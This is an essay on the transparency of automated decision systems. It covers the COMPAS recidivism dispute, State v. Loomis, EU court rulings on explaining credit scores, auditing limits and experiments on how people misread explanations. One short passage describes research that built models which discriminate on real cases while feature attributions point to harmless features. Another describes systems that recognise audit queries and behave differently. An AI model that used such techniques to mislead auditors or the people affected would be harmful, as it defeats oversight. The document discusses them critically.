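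Among black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, using a different definition of fairness in which a given score should mean the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's figures partly support this reply, since 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high score reoffended.

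In ProPublica's data, about 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have settled that disagreement, because both sides could count the errors without it.

The formula mattered more for determining whether race, or something closely related to it, raised a defendant's score. ProPublica fitted its own logistic regression to the scores and found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later offences.

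Rudin, Wang and Coker challenged this result in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) by reconstructing the part of COMPAS that depends on age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, like the loan formula, so each extra year of age should change the score by the same amount. Rudin and her colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age, reasoning that a defendant with no other risk factors gets points for age alone. If the guide were correct, these scores would lie on a straight line, but their slope changes with age. For the general score, each extra year took off about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that.

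Only the company can check these estimates. The researchers had none of the twelve questionnaire items on education and work or the ten on substance abuse, so they had to assume that, for most ages, at least one defendant in their data had the lowest possible risk on both subjects.

"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" concludes that ProPublica's finding about race was invalid because its regression assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published results instead sort defendants into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. These bands are crude because, according to the paper's reconstruction of COMPAS, a 26-year-old scores about 0.7 points more than a 44-year-old with the same record, but ProPublica's regression treats them as the same age. If the black defendants in the middle band were younger on average than the white ones, part of the effect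 of age would have looked like an effect of race. The criticism may therefore be right in substance, but neither side could check its account against the real COMPAS formula.

Northpointe replied in 2020 that the equation in its guide was an "informal description" for practitioners and that any transformation of the variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that age may indeed enter the score nonlinearly. They objected that an equation is hardly informal, and that practitioners and reporters could easily misread it the way they had.

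Their own description of COMPAS as based on 137 variables had also been misleading, because the violence score uses at most 26. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant complains of the same error by other researchers and explains that most of the 137 items concern defendants' needs and do not affect the risk score.

According to Rudin and her colleagues, Northpointe claimed that COMPAS was simply logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If so, secrecy was almost the only barrier to explaining it, because experts spent years disagreeing about a model they could probably have understood at once if they had seen it.

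Secret weights also make mistakes in the inputs harder to correct. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* says that a Mr Rodríguez failed to get parole because of an erroneous score. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler wrote in 2017 that he had found a wrong answer on his questionnaire but could not show how much it mattered without knowing the weights. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether the scores were mistakes.

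### State v. Loomis

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis argued that this kind of secrecy violated his right to due process. A court had sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report that included high COMPAS scores. His lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that Loomis could not challenge the scientific validity of a proprietary assessment. According to the summary in Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the State answered that he had seen his scores and itemised answers and could challenge any inaccuracies.

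The State's answer was sound only for checking whether the inputs were true, which Loomis could do. Without the weights, he could not tell which inputs had raised his scores. He also could not look up how often COMPAS was wrong about people like him. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court itself noted that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated the software for its own population.

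The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016 but limited how courts may use the scores. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) quotes the conditions. Judges may not use a risk score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also carry a written warning about its limitations, including that the developer has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.

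Judges who read such a warning learn that information is missing, but they don't receive it. Rudin and colleagues quote the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's observation that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. They add that a judge who doesn't know how many points a defendant received for age or criminal history will find it hard to adjust the score for an omitted factor, such as a new drug treatment programme. Northpointe maintains that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the logic. Yet Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a concurring opinion that the judges had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief, according to the text of *State v. Eric L. Loomis*.

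The case does not show how the secrecy affected Loomis. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody could test that claim, even with a published formula. The ruling settled what due process required in Wisconsin, but not whether the scores were accurate.

### Trade secrets before the EU Court of Justice

People in the European Union have a stronger legal position because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It also entitles the people concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, but two rulings on credit scores have largely settled the question.

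The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman credit after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but claimed trade secrecy over the data it had used and the weights. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied scores to lenders. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in case C-634/21, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there could be a gap in the law, because only the lender would have a duty to provide the information, and it generally wouldn't have it.

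In the second case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which would not fully explain the assessment. The Court ruled in February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she might not understand it. The Court suggested that the company could meet this requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

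The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A company that claims a trade secret must instead give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. Loomis had no such intermediary. If the invented bank were in Austria, a judge could read the formula and check that having one fewer missed payment would have changed the decision, even if the applicant never saw the weights. But the applicant would have to rely on the judge's understanding, and on the authority having the staff to examine what it receives.

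Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement does not clearly cover it. It is uncertain how useful the right will be before those duties apply.

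In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. But the official commentary on the regulation does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender could comply by writing "debt ratio" and "missed payments". The applicant would then know which facts mattered most, but not, for example, that a debt ratio of 0.4 would have been low enough.

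### Explanations from the party that keeps the secret

All these rules rely to some extent on the honesty of the company that gives the explanation. Suppose the bank secretly deducts 0.4 points from everyone who lives in certain postcodes. An applicant in one of these postcodes has a debt ratio of 0.5, one missed payment and an f17 of 0.5. She would have scored 0.2, but the deduction lowers her score to −0.2, and the bank refuses her. The bank correctly tells her that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, because she would then have scored 0.3. She would also have got it at a different address, but the bank leaves that out. The counterfactual she receives is correct, but it gives her no reason to suspect the postcode rule.

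Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that post-hoc explanations in general may fail to give the actual reasons for a decision, even if nobody intends to deceive, because they are not unique and come after the decision. Babic and Cohen recommend interpretable models instead, but warn that these are sometimes less accurate.

A company that intends to deceive can give false explanations, not just selective ones. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, tested two popular feature attribution methods, which query a model with altered versions of a real input. The altered inputs often look unlike real ones, so a model can respond to them differently. The researchers built models that discriminated on real cases while the attributions pointed to harmless features. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer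 problem*, compare a company that lies about its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for a discriminatory reason and blames their shoes. A person who receives one explanation cannot detect the lie, though someone who collects many might, after a potentially long search, find two that contradict each other.

An explanation from the bank is still useful because it commits the bank to a claim that others can test. If the applicant returns with a clean payment record and the same debts, and the bank refuses her again, she has evidence that the explanation was false or the model has changed.

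Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) are more pessimistic in *The Case Against Explainability*. They argue that the law requires reasons mainly because having to give them makes human decision makers more careful. Having its output explained later does not make a model more careful. They find that explanations for the people affected serve only one of the law's purposes well, strengthening the decision maker's authority, and that companies could therefore use them to make people accept decisions they ought to challenge. But people at the bank choose the features, and a manager who knows that a court may ask about the postcode rule has a reason to drop it. The argument is therefore more convincing for explanations that nobody will check.

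### How much auditors can see

The developers of large general-purpose AI models have recently become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM received 95, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and what effects that use has. The researchers also changed their criteria, so not all of the fall reflects a change in behaviour. The index does not measure whether the disclosures are true.

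Without disclosure, auditors often have to rely on queries. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the weights and internal calculations, and grey-box access lets them inspect some of these. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developers built the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results.

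An auditor with only black-box access can prove a fault exists by finding one example, but she cannot prove there are no faults. If 3,000 randomly chosen applications produce no error, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only for applications like the ones she tried. She could easily miss a rule that affects only one small village. A company that recognises an auditor's queries can also treat them differently, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests.

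Access to real outcomes can be as valuable as access to the model. ProPublica knew little about the COMPAS formula but could measure its errors because the county had to release the scores. Such independent checks had been uncommon. ProPublica cites a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 US risk assessment methods, which found that most had been tested for validity in only one or two American studies, often by the tool's developers. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reports a validation at a New Mexico jail, where the previous one was by Jackson and Mendoza, who also represented Northpointe in the dispute about age.

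### Verifying the process instead of publishing the model

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a decision maker to account. Reading code does not always reveal what it will do, and the published code may not be the code that the company ran. They propose that organisations design systems so that outsiders can verify certain facts about them without seeing the whole system or having to trust the company.

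The bank could do this in two steps. Before accepting applications, it publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from its formula. Nobody can work out the formula from the string, and the bank cannot later produce a different formula that matches it. After each decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed formula gives this result for this applicant's data, without revealing the weights. The refused applicant can then be sure that the bank applied the same formula to her as to everyone else and did not alter it after seeing her name.

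This guards against an arbitrary or dishonest bank better than publication alone would. However, the applicant still doesn't learn what would have changed the decision, and a bank could apply an unfair formula consistently. Kroll and his colleagues therefore also want designers to decide in advance which properties a system must have, such as ignoring a protected characteristic, and to build it so that they can prove it has them. Somebody still has to choose those properties, and Eaglin, a legal scholar who examined how developers build tools for predicting reoffending, found that they make normative judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment without legal guidance. A proof about the finished formula also couldn't show why the bank decided to count missed payments from years ago. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers document their choices, including the options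 they rejected.

The case for verification instead of disclosure is strongest when publication would let applicants game the score, which depends on the feature. Selbst and Barocas point out that some characteristics cannot be changed, and that some ways of raising a score also improve the quality it is meant to measure. An applicant who learns the loan formula and cuts her debt ratio from 0.5 to 0.4 gets the loan and also has less debt. But each additional direct debit raises f17 by 0.2, so the refused applicant could set up four more, raising her f17 to 1.3 and her score to 0.02, and get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

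A bank worried about this could keep f17 secret, but applicants might still learn to manipulate it by sharing their experiences, and meanwhile no outsider could point out how easy that is. Dropping the feature would remove both the opportunity for manipulation and the reason for secrecy. The case for keeping COMPAS secret is also weaker than it looks, since researchers have built public rules short enough to memorise that predict reoffending about as accurately. The risk of gaming is a better argument for secrecy in areas such as fraud detection, where the people trying to learn the rules are often the ones the model is meant to catch. Even there, it doesn't justify refusing a court or regulator confidential access.

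## What experiments show about technical illiteracy

Even if the bank published its loan formula, code, training data and test results, the refused applicant would still have to understand them. Experiments are a good way to study technical illiteracy because researchers can give the same material to people with different training and compare their conclusions. Many experiments, however, only ask participants to rate their own understanding of an explanation or their trust in the model, and both ratings can rise while participants continue to draw wrong conclusions.

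### Four skills and typical mistakes

Technical literacy includes being able to read code, numbers and charts, and knowing what training does and what an explanation method is meant to show. Someone can have one of these skills without the others.

Code can mislead even when it looks like English. Suppose the bank's program contains the expression min(missed, 3). This gives the smaller of the two numbers, so the bank never counts more than three missed payments. An applicant who has never programmed may think that the bank counts a minimum of three against everyone.

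People can easily mistake probabilities for guarantees. If a model correctly gives each of a hundred loan applicants a 90 per cent chance of repaying, about ten will still default, and the model's figure may be wrong. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, summarise a workshop of 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. They explain that a model's "confidence" is usually the highest of the scores it gives to the possible answers. In deep neural networks this score can be a poor guide to how often the answer is correct, especially for cases unlike the training data.

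Accuracy figures cause similar problems. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fieldwork in which business analysts treated a model's accuracy as a measure of its overall quality, while data scientists looked for the kinds of error behind it. If 95 of every 100 loan applicants would repay, a model that approves everyone is 95 per cent accurate but useless to the bank, because it rejects none of the five who wouldn't.

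Some mistakes come from not knowing how training works. A loan officer who overrules the model and approves a reliable customer may expect it to score similar customers higher afterwards. But the model's weights stay the same until developers retrain it, and retraining helps only if the new data include the customer's repayments.

People also misread the output of explanation methods. An attribution that takes 1.0 point off for missed payments does not show that missing a payment causes people to default later, since illness might cause both. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, report that clients of their consultancy sometimes assumed such causal links. They also report that clients often preferred the simplified explanation to the model, although the explanation was much less accurate. These are anecdotes without numbers,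 from a firm that argues for validation over explanation.

Skill in one of these areas may not help in another. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) found that students' skill at reading infographics made no significant difference to how they interpreted AI explanations. But the students knew little about fungi, the subject of the explanations, which may have limited both good and bad infographic readers.

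### Developers writing for nurses and patients

An applicant without these skills needs someone to explain the model in words she understands, and that job often falls to developers. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* reports two experiments that tested how well 194 developers could do it. They were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, and most had some experience of data science from research, internships or jobs. They had also received 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab session on explaining models.

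The participants had to explain an imaginary low-cost device for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients' homes. The device's model would grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), using a picture of the eye and the patient's age and gender. The researchers supplied a trained neural network and data. Each participant spent about eight hours writing two explanations, one of the system in general and one of a single diagnosis.

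The experiments tested whether a written policy would improve the explanations. In the first, 124 participants each received one of six versions of the policy. Three versions used one sentence from the US government's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which asks for plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. The other three added detailed requirements, such as describing the system's limitations and writing for untrained users at an eighth-grade reading level (age 13 to 14). Within each set, one version said the policy was meant to help people and AI work together, one said it was meant to preserve people's dignity, and one gave no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance. In the second experiment, all 70 participants received the detailed requirements and were graded on following them. They wrote a handbook for nurses and a handout for patients.

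The researchers checked the explanations against nine of the policy's requirements and looked separately for four ways an explanation could fail its readers. Two raters assessed 40 explanations to test the reliability of this second check, and they agreed almost perfectly. The researchers measured reading level with a standard readability formula.

The policy's length and stated purpose made little difference. Grading raised compliance with most requirements, but even then only 20 per cent of participants reported which personal data the system used, and 47 per cent told people how to report misuse or harm. Only four explanations of a diagnosis met the reading level. In the first experiment, participants often claimed to have complied when they clearly hadn't, although many admitted they didn't know how to write accessibly. One objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't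 typically required of software experts".

The researchers judged that people without machine-learning expertise probably could not understand about 88 per cent of the solutions, and grading did not reduce this share. In the first experiment, 98 per cent of the explanations of a diagnosis marked the parts of the picture that had influenced the model, often with no guidance on how to read the marks. Some participants misused the explanation tools. One attributed a diagnosis to "image_embedding_973", an internal quantity of the network. Another printed attribution scores for the top row of pixels as a bare list of numbers. About a fifth of the explanations for patients also required medical knowledge.

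A few participants did write something a patient could use. One handout included a summary telling the patient that the scan showed a serious condition that could lead to blindness, and that she should see an eye specialist urgently. But even the best handouts contained far more information than the clinicians the researchers consulted preferred, such as instructions for reading the marked picture. A short summary of the result and the next step can serve a patient well without helping her understand the model, but she would need to know more to dispute the diagnosis.

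No nurses or patients tested the explanations, so the 88 per cent is the researchers' own estimate. The researchers had interviewed patients, medical professionals and regulators beforehand, but they acknowledge that their own backgrounds may have made them more critical than ordinary users. Such estimates call for caution, because an earlier experiment showed that technical experts can misjudge how users will react. In *What is Interpretable?* (2018), 14 doctors rated their confidence in a decision-support system, and 30 computer scientists guessed what an average doctor would say. The guesses differed from the doctors' ratings, and giving the doctors more evidence did not always increase their trust. However, the sample was small, and the doctors rated their confidence, not their understanding.

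### Data scientists misreading their own tools

Experts may also misunderstand the explanations they pass on to others. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) by planting errors in 1994 US census data, which a model used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model then treated being 38 as a sign of a high income.

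Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored a dataset and a model trained on it, using one of two tools. Six used charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP, a feature attribution method, to explain a model made of many decision trees. All eleven had a printed tutorial. On average, they noticed 2.5 of six problems. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, but only four noticed anything odd about age 38. One participant who saw the jump at 38 commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

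The researchers then asked 197 people with experience of machine learning what the axes of the charts represented. The axis that showed each feature's score was accurately described by 5.6 per cent for charts of a single prediction and by 1.9 per cent for charts of the whole model. Roughly half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them took the scores to be the model's predictions or the correct answers. Some of the others may have understood the charts better than their answers showed, since it is hard to describe an axis in writing.

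About half of the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did.

People who had used machine learning for longer answered more questions about the charts correctly and were less willing to deploy the model. This correlation doesn't prove that training caused the difference. But one participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the jump around age 38. Participants also read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less mental effort, so a clearer explanation can reduce the technical literacy readers need.

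Later studies partly support this account, but none of those described here repeats the experiment. Rozario and Čevora cite Krishna and colleagues (2022), who found that popular explanation methods can give conflicting results about which features matter and even about whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. Most developers resolved these conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), experienced participants generally found two explanation systems easy to understand, but only one less experienced participant did. Half of the experienced developers saw some benefit for finding faults, and the other half were neutral. But Kaur's data scientists had also felt confident, so ratings like these don't establish whether expert users now read such tools correctly. The misuse of tools in the retinopathy experiment is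 more direct evidence that the problem has continued.

### Two groups looking at the same numbers

Ehsan and colleagues asked whether people with and without a background in AI interpret explanations differently. They recruited 96 undergraduates on an AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming. The second group came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava.

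The robots behaved identically but explained themselves in different ways. One gave reasons for its moves in ordinary English. Another only announced its moves, for instance "I will move right". The third displayed Q-values, its numerical estimates of how useful each possible move would be. The numbers had no labels, so even someone who knew about Q-values could not tell which number belonged to which move.

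Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired and whether they deserved a second chance. Overall, the robot that gave reasons came first and the one that showed numbers came last. But the students had about twice the other group's odds of ranking the robot that showed numbers higher. They also considered it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, although neither gave reasons.

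*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) reports that the students associated the robots' numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking even when they didn't fully understand them. Some people without an AI background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers. So the students' training had given them a different reason to trust the numbers but hadn't taught them to ask what the numbers meant. The paper warns that a company could exploit this trust by displaying manipulated numbers.

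The groups were similar in age and level of education, but they may have differed in other ways, such as their reasons for taking part. The rankings had no right answers, so the experiment measured people's impressions of the explanations, not who understood them better.

### Plain language and conversation

One way to help people who can't read a chart is to describe it in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had a large language model describe explanation charts from seven decision scenarios, using images of the charts and some background information. The 128 participants rated charts with and without the text. On five-point scales, their ratings of how well they felt they understood the AI system were 0.35 points higher with the text, and their ratings of how much they trusted it were 0.26 points higher. Ratings rose most among people with the least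 previous exposure to explanation methods.

These gains in perceived understanding are modest, and Truss and colleagues did not objectively measure whether participants' ideas about the models became more accurate. Clear sentences might make people feel that they understand a chart without enabling them to predict anything about the model.

Plain wording can also leave out a qualification the reader needs. The refused applicant might read that her missed payments counted against her more than her debts did, but not that this is true only in comparison with the bank's typical applicant.

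A chart may misrepresent the machine-learning model it explains, and a language model that describes the chart in text may introduce further errors. A reader who needed the text because she couldn't read the chart would have trouble noticing either kind of error. Truss and colleagues cite research in which incorrect explanations gave people wrong ideas about how to reason, even when the AI's advice was correct.

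Conversational systems let people ask about the model instead of reading a fixed text. An applicant could ask what would have happened with one missed payment and then check the answer against another case. According to Truss and colleagues, such systems have helped people perform better on objective tasks, but they rely on users knowing what to ask. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. The conversational interface improved people's understanding and increased their trust. But users of both relied on the AI too much, and conversations powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspected that the explanations had led people to think they understood more than they did.

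### Short lessons and the EU's literacy rule

Teaching people about machine learning could help them with every model they encounter. Chiang and Yin tested short tutorials in a randomised experiment (*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, 2022). Some participants received no tutorial. For the others, the researchers varied whether the tutorial was interactive and whether it covered machine learning in general or the particular model participants would use.

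An interactive tutorial about the particular model reduced overreliance among people who were already fairly good at the task, but tutorials did not change how much weaker participants relied on the model. A plausible reason is that people can use a warning about a model's mistakes only if they can recognise those mistakes. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that explanations of a model can't reveal its errors unless people bring some knowledge of their own.

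From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, a sufficient level of AI literacy. Companies could decide how to do this, taking into account people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they use the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training. The proposal was part of the package that became the amending law of July 2026, so the Act's original wording may no longer describe what companies must do.

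Even in its original form, Article 4 covered training for loan officers and others working for a bank, but not for applicants. A trained loan officer might help an applicant by noticing that the model's confidence is not a guarantee. But participants in the retinopathy experiment had several hours of relevant teaching and still wrote explanations that outsiders would struggle to follow. A company could meet a general training requirement without its staff becoming any better at explaining a decision.

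### Participants with nothing at stake

Most people in these experiments had no personal interest in the decision. They lost nothing if they misunderstood a robot on an imaginary planet, whereas someone refused a loan may lose a house. She might spend a weekend studying the bank's letter and ask a friend to check the arithmetic, in which case short experiments underestimate what she could understand. Or she might be too upset to read past the first line, or focus on whichever factor seems most unfair. Paying participants for correct answers can make them more attentive, but it doesn't give them a reason to want a particular answer to be true.

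An experiment's design can also exaggerate the benefit of an explanation. Truss's participants saw charts with and without the extra text and may have guessed which version the researchers hoped would do better. One session can't show whether people remember what they learned or recognise the same mistake in another model. Kaur and colleagues caution that a longer study might have revealed different behaviour.

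A trial at a bank would be more informative because it would measure what people do with an explanation when the result matters to them. The bank could randomly send some refused applicants its usual letter and others a plain-language explanation. Researchers could then count how many in each group found real errors in their data, challenged decisions that later proved wrong, or wasted months improving something that did not affect their score.

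### Relying on someone else's reading

People routinely depend on doctors and lawyers for knowledge they lack, and could depend on data scientists in the same way. *Trust in Data Science* (2020), based on fieldwork in a company, shows how this can go wrong when the experts want their own model to be accepted. The data scientists found it difficult to explain particular decisions, so they explained how the algorithm worked in general, which few business staff found useful. They then stressed the importance of the model's results and played down the need to understand them, and "implicit trust" replaced a detailed explanation.

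An independent intermediary would have less reason to defend the model. One participant in the workshop described by Bhatt and colleagues suggested a new profession for medicine, made up of people trained in both clinical practice and machine learning, because doctors may have no time to learn how each model fails. Participants also worried about unequal access to such help. If a model screens applications to rent a flat, brokers and well-connected applicants may learn how to improve the next application, while disadvantaged applicants keep getting refused. One participant proposed simpler models with explanations that people could act on, which would reduce the need for an intermediary.

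An adviser may still misread the model, as many of the data scientists in Kaur's study did. The applicant can't check the adviser's reasoning, but she can ask the adviser to predict what the bank would decide if, for example, she had one missed payment instead of two. If the bank will rerun her application with that change, she can check the prediction. A few correct predictions are better evidence that the adviser understands the model than a confident manner is, but only for cases like hers. For a small loan, the adviser's fee could also exceed what she stands to gain.

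## What mathematics and experiments show about complexity

A trained adviser could explain the bank's three-feature formula to the refused applicant in a few minutes. If the model had 300 interacting features, the adviser could not explain it even with access to every document. Mathematicians can study complexity by counting a model's parts and proving how much work a computer must do to answer questions about it. Such proofs don't show what people can follow, so researchers have also run experiments testing how well people understand models of different sizes.

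### Size, interaction and nonlinearity

A large model can still be easy to consult. If the bank scored applicants with a weighted sum of 300 features, the adviser could look up the weight on missed payments, −0.5, and tell any applicant that another missed payment would lower their score by 0.5, without looking at the other 299 weights.

She loses this shortcut when features interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the bank adds a weight for every pair of features. The effect of a missed payment is now its own weight plus 299 terms that depend on the applicant's other features, so it differs from one applicant to the next. The model's 300 features form 44,850 pairs, compared with 66 for a model with a dozen features. At ten seconds a weight, the adviser would need almost sixteen eight-hour days to read the weights for all the pairs, and she would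 have forgotten most of them by the end.

Nonlinearity means that equal steps in a feature change the output by unequal amounts. An example is the age curve that Rudin and her colleagues reconstructed for COMPAS, which anyone can read off a chart. Interaction between features is strictly a form of nonlinearity too, but a curve for a single feature involves none.

*(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that working memory holds about seven items, give or take two. With practice, people can hold more information because they learn to treat several items as one. For example, a loan officer thinks of a debt ratio as a single fact, although calculating it takes several additions and a division.

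Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who also writes on philosophy, asks which properties of neural networks are enough on their own to make a model opaque. He asks this separately about a model's outputs and about how training produced its weights. To test a property, he adds it to a small model that everyone finds transparent, such as a short decision tree, and sees whether the model becomes opaque.

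| Property added | Enough to hide why the model gives its outputs? | Enough to hide how training produced the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values on a sliding scale, not just yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal quantities with no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: learning from small batches of data in a random order | No | Yes, unless the order makes no difference to the result |

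Nonlinearity doesn't make a model impossible to understand, because people cope with it all the time, for example when a tax rate changes at a threshold. Søgaard dismisses instrumentality because scientists constantly combine quantities, as when they use mass as shorthand for volume times density. But no one could follow a decision tree with millions of nested conditions.

The philosopher John Zerilli disagrees about nonlinearity. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, he calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, intelligible if she can inspect it piece by piece, and merely tractable if she can only compute it. He counts long rule lists and random forests as intelligible but neural networks as merely tractable, because nobody can disentangle how their inputs affect one another. Søgaard objects that small nonlinear trees are perfectly clear. He adds that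 programmers can generally translate a neural network into a decision tree, so it would be odd if only one of the two were intelligible.

Søgaard is right about small models. The formula *xy* is easy to understand, although its two features interact. But size becomes a problem sooner when features interact. A reader can look up 300 separate weights one at a time, but can't do the same with 300 interacting features, because the effect of each depends on others. Zerilli's distinction is therefore still useful in practice.

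Søgaard also hypothesizes that people can understand why any small model gives its outputs. Whether this is true depends on what counts as small. Suppose a model takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself and then by 4, and repeats this fifty times. The rule fits on one line, but a difference in the tenth decimal place of the starting number roughly doubles with each repetition until it completely changes the result. An expert can run the rule but can't say in general which starting numbers lead to a high result. This example refutes the hypothesis unless the fifty steps count towards the model's size. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, makes a similar comparison with three bodies moving under gravity, where physicists know the equations but have no general solution that gives the bodies' positions.

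### How far what-if questions go

Ed Felten argued on the Princeton CITP blog that complexity can prevent only an overall understanding of a model, because one can always rerun the model with a different age or income. He is right about any change that someone has already specified, since running even a very large model once takes little compute and gives an exact answer.

The refused applicant, however, doesn't know which change would have got her the loan, so someone has to search for it. Suppose all 300 features are yes-or-no facts. Changing one at a time takes 300 runs, changing two at a time takes 44,850, and changing three at a time takes 4,455,100. There are about 1.4 billion billion sets of ten, and trying them all at a million runs a second would take some 44,000 years. Felten's claim therefore holds for short lists of changes but not for finding the best combination by trial and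 error.

She may also need some of the big picture to plan ahead. If she spends a year paying off debts, her income and length of employment will change too, and an answer that assumed everything else stayed the same may no longer apply.

In the comments under his post, Felten offers a different argument for accepting complexity: people can often estimate a model's error rate statistically without understanding the model, and designers can have a system switch to a simpler algorithm when its errors increase. This is a good argument for a bank with thousands of similar loans, but a commenter pointed out that it is less reassuring where a single failure could be catastrophic, as in a jet or a nuclear reactor.

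### Two models with the same attribution

Feature attributions are meant to spare people the search by reducing a complex model to one number per feature. The most influential method adapts one that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It starts from a baseline input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch. The size of a change can depend on which features have already been switched, so the method covers every possible order. A feature's Shapley attribution is the average change in output when that feature is switched, taken over all orders.

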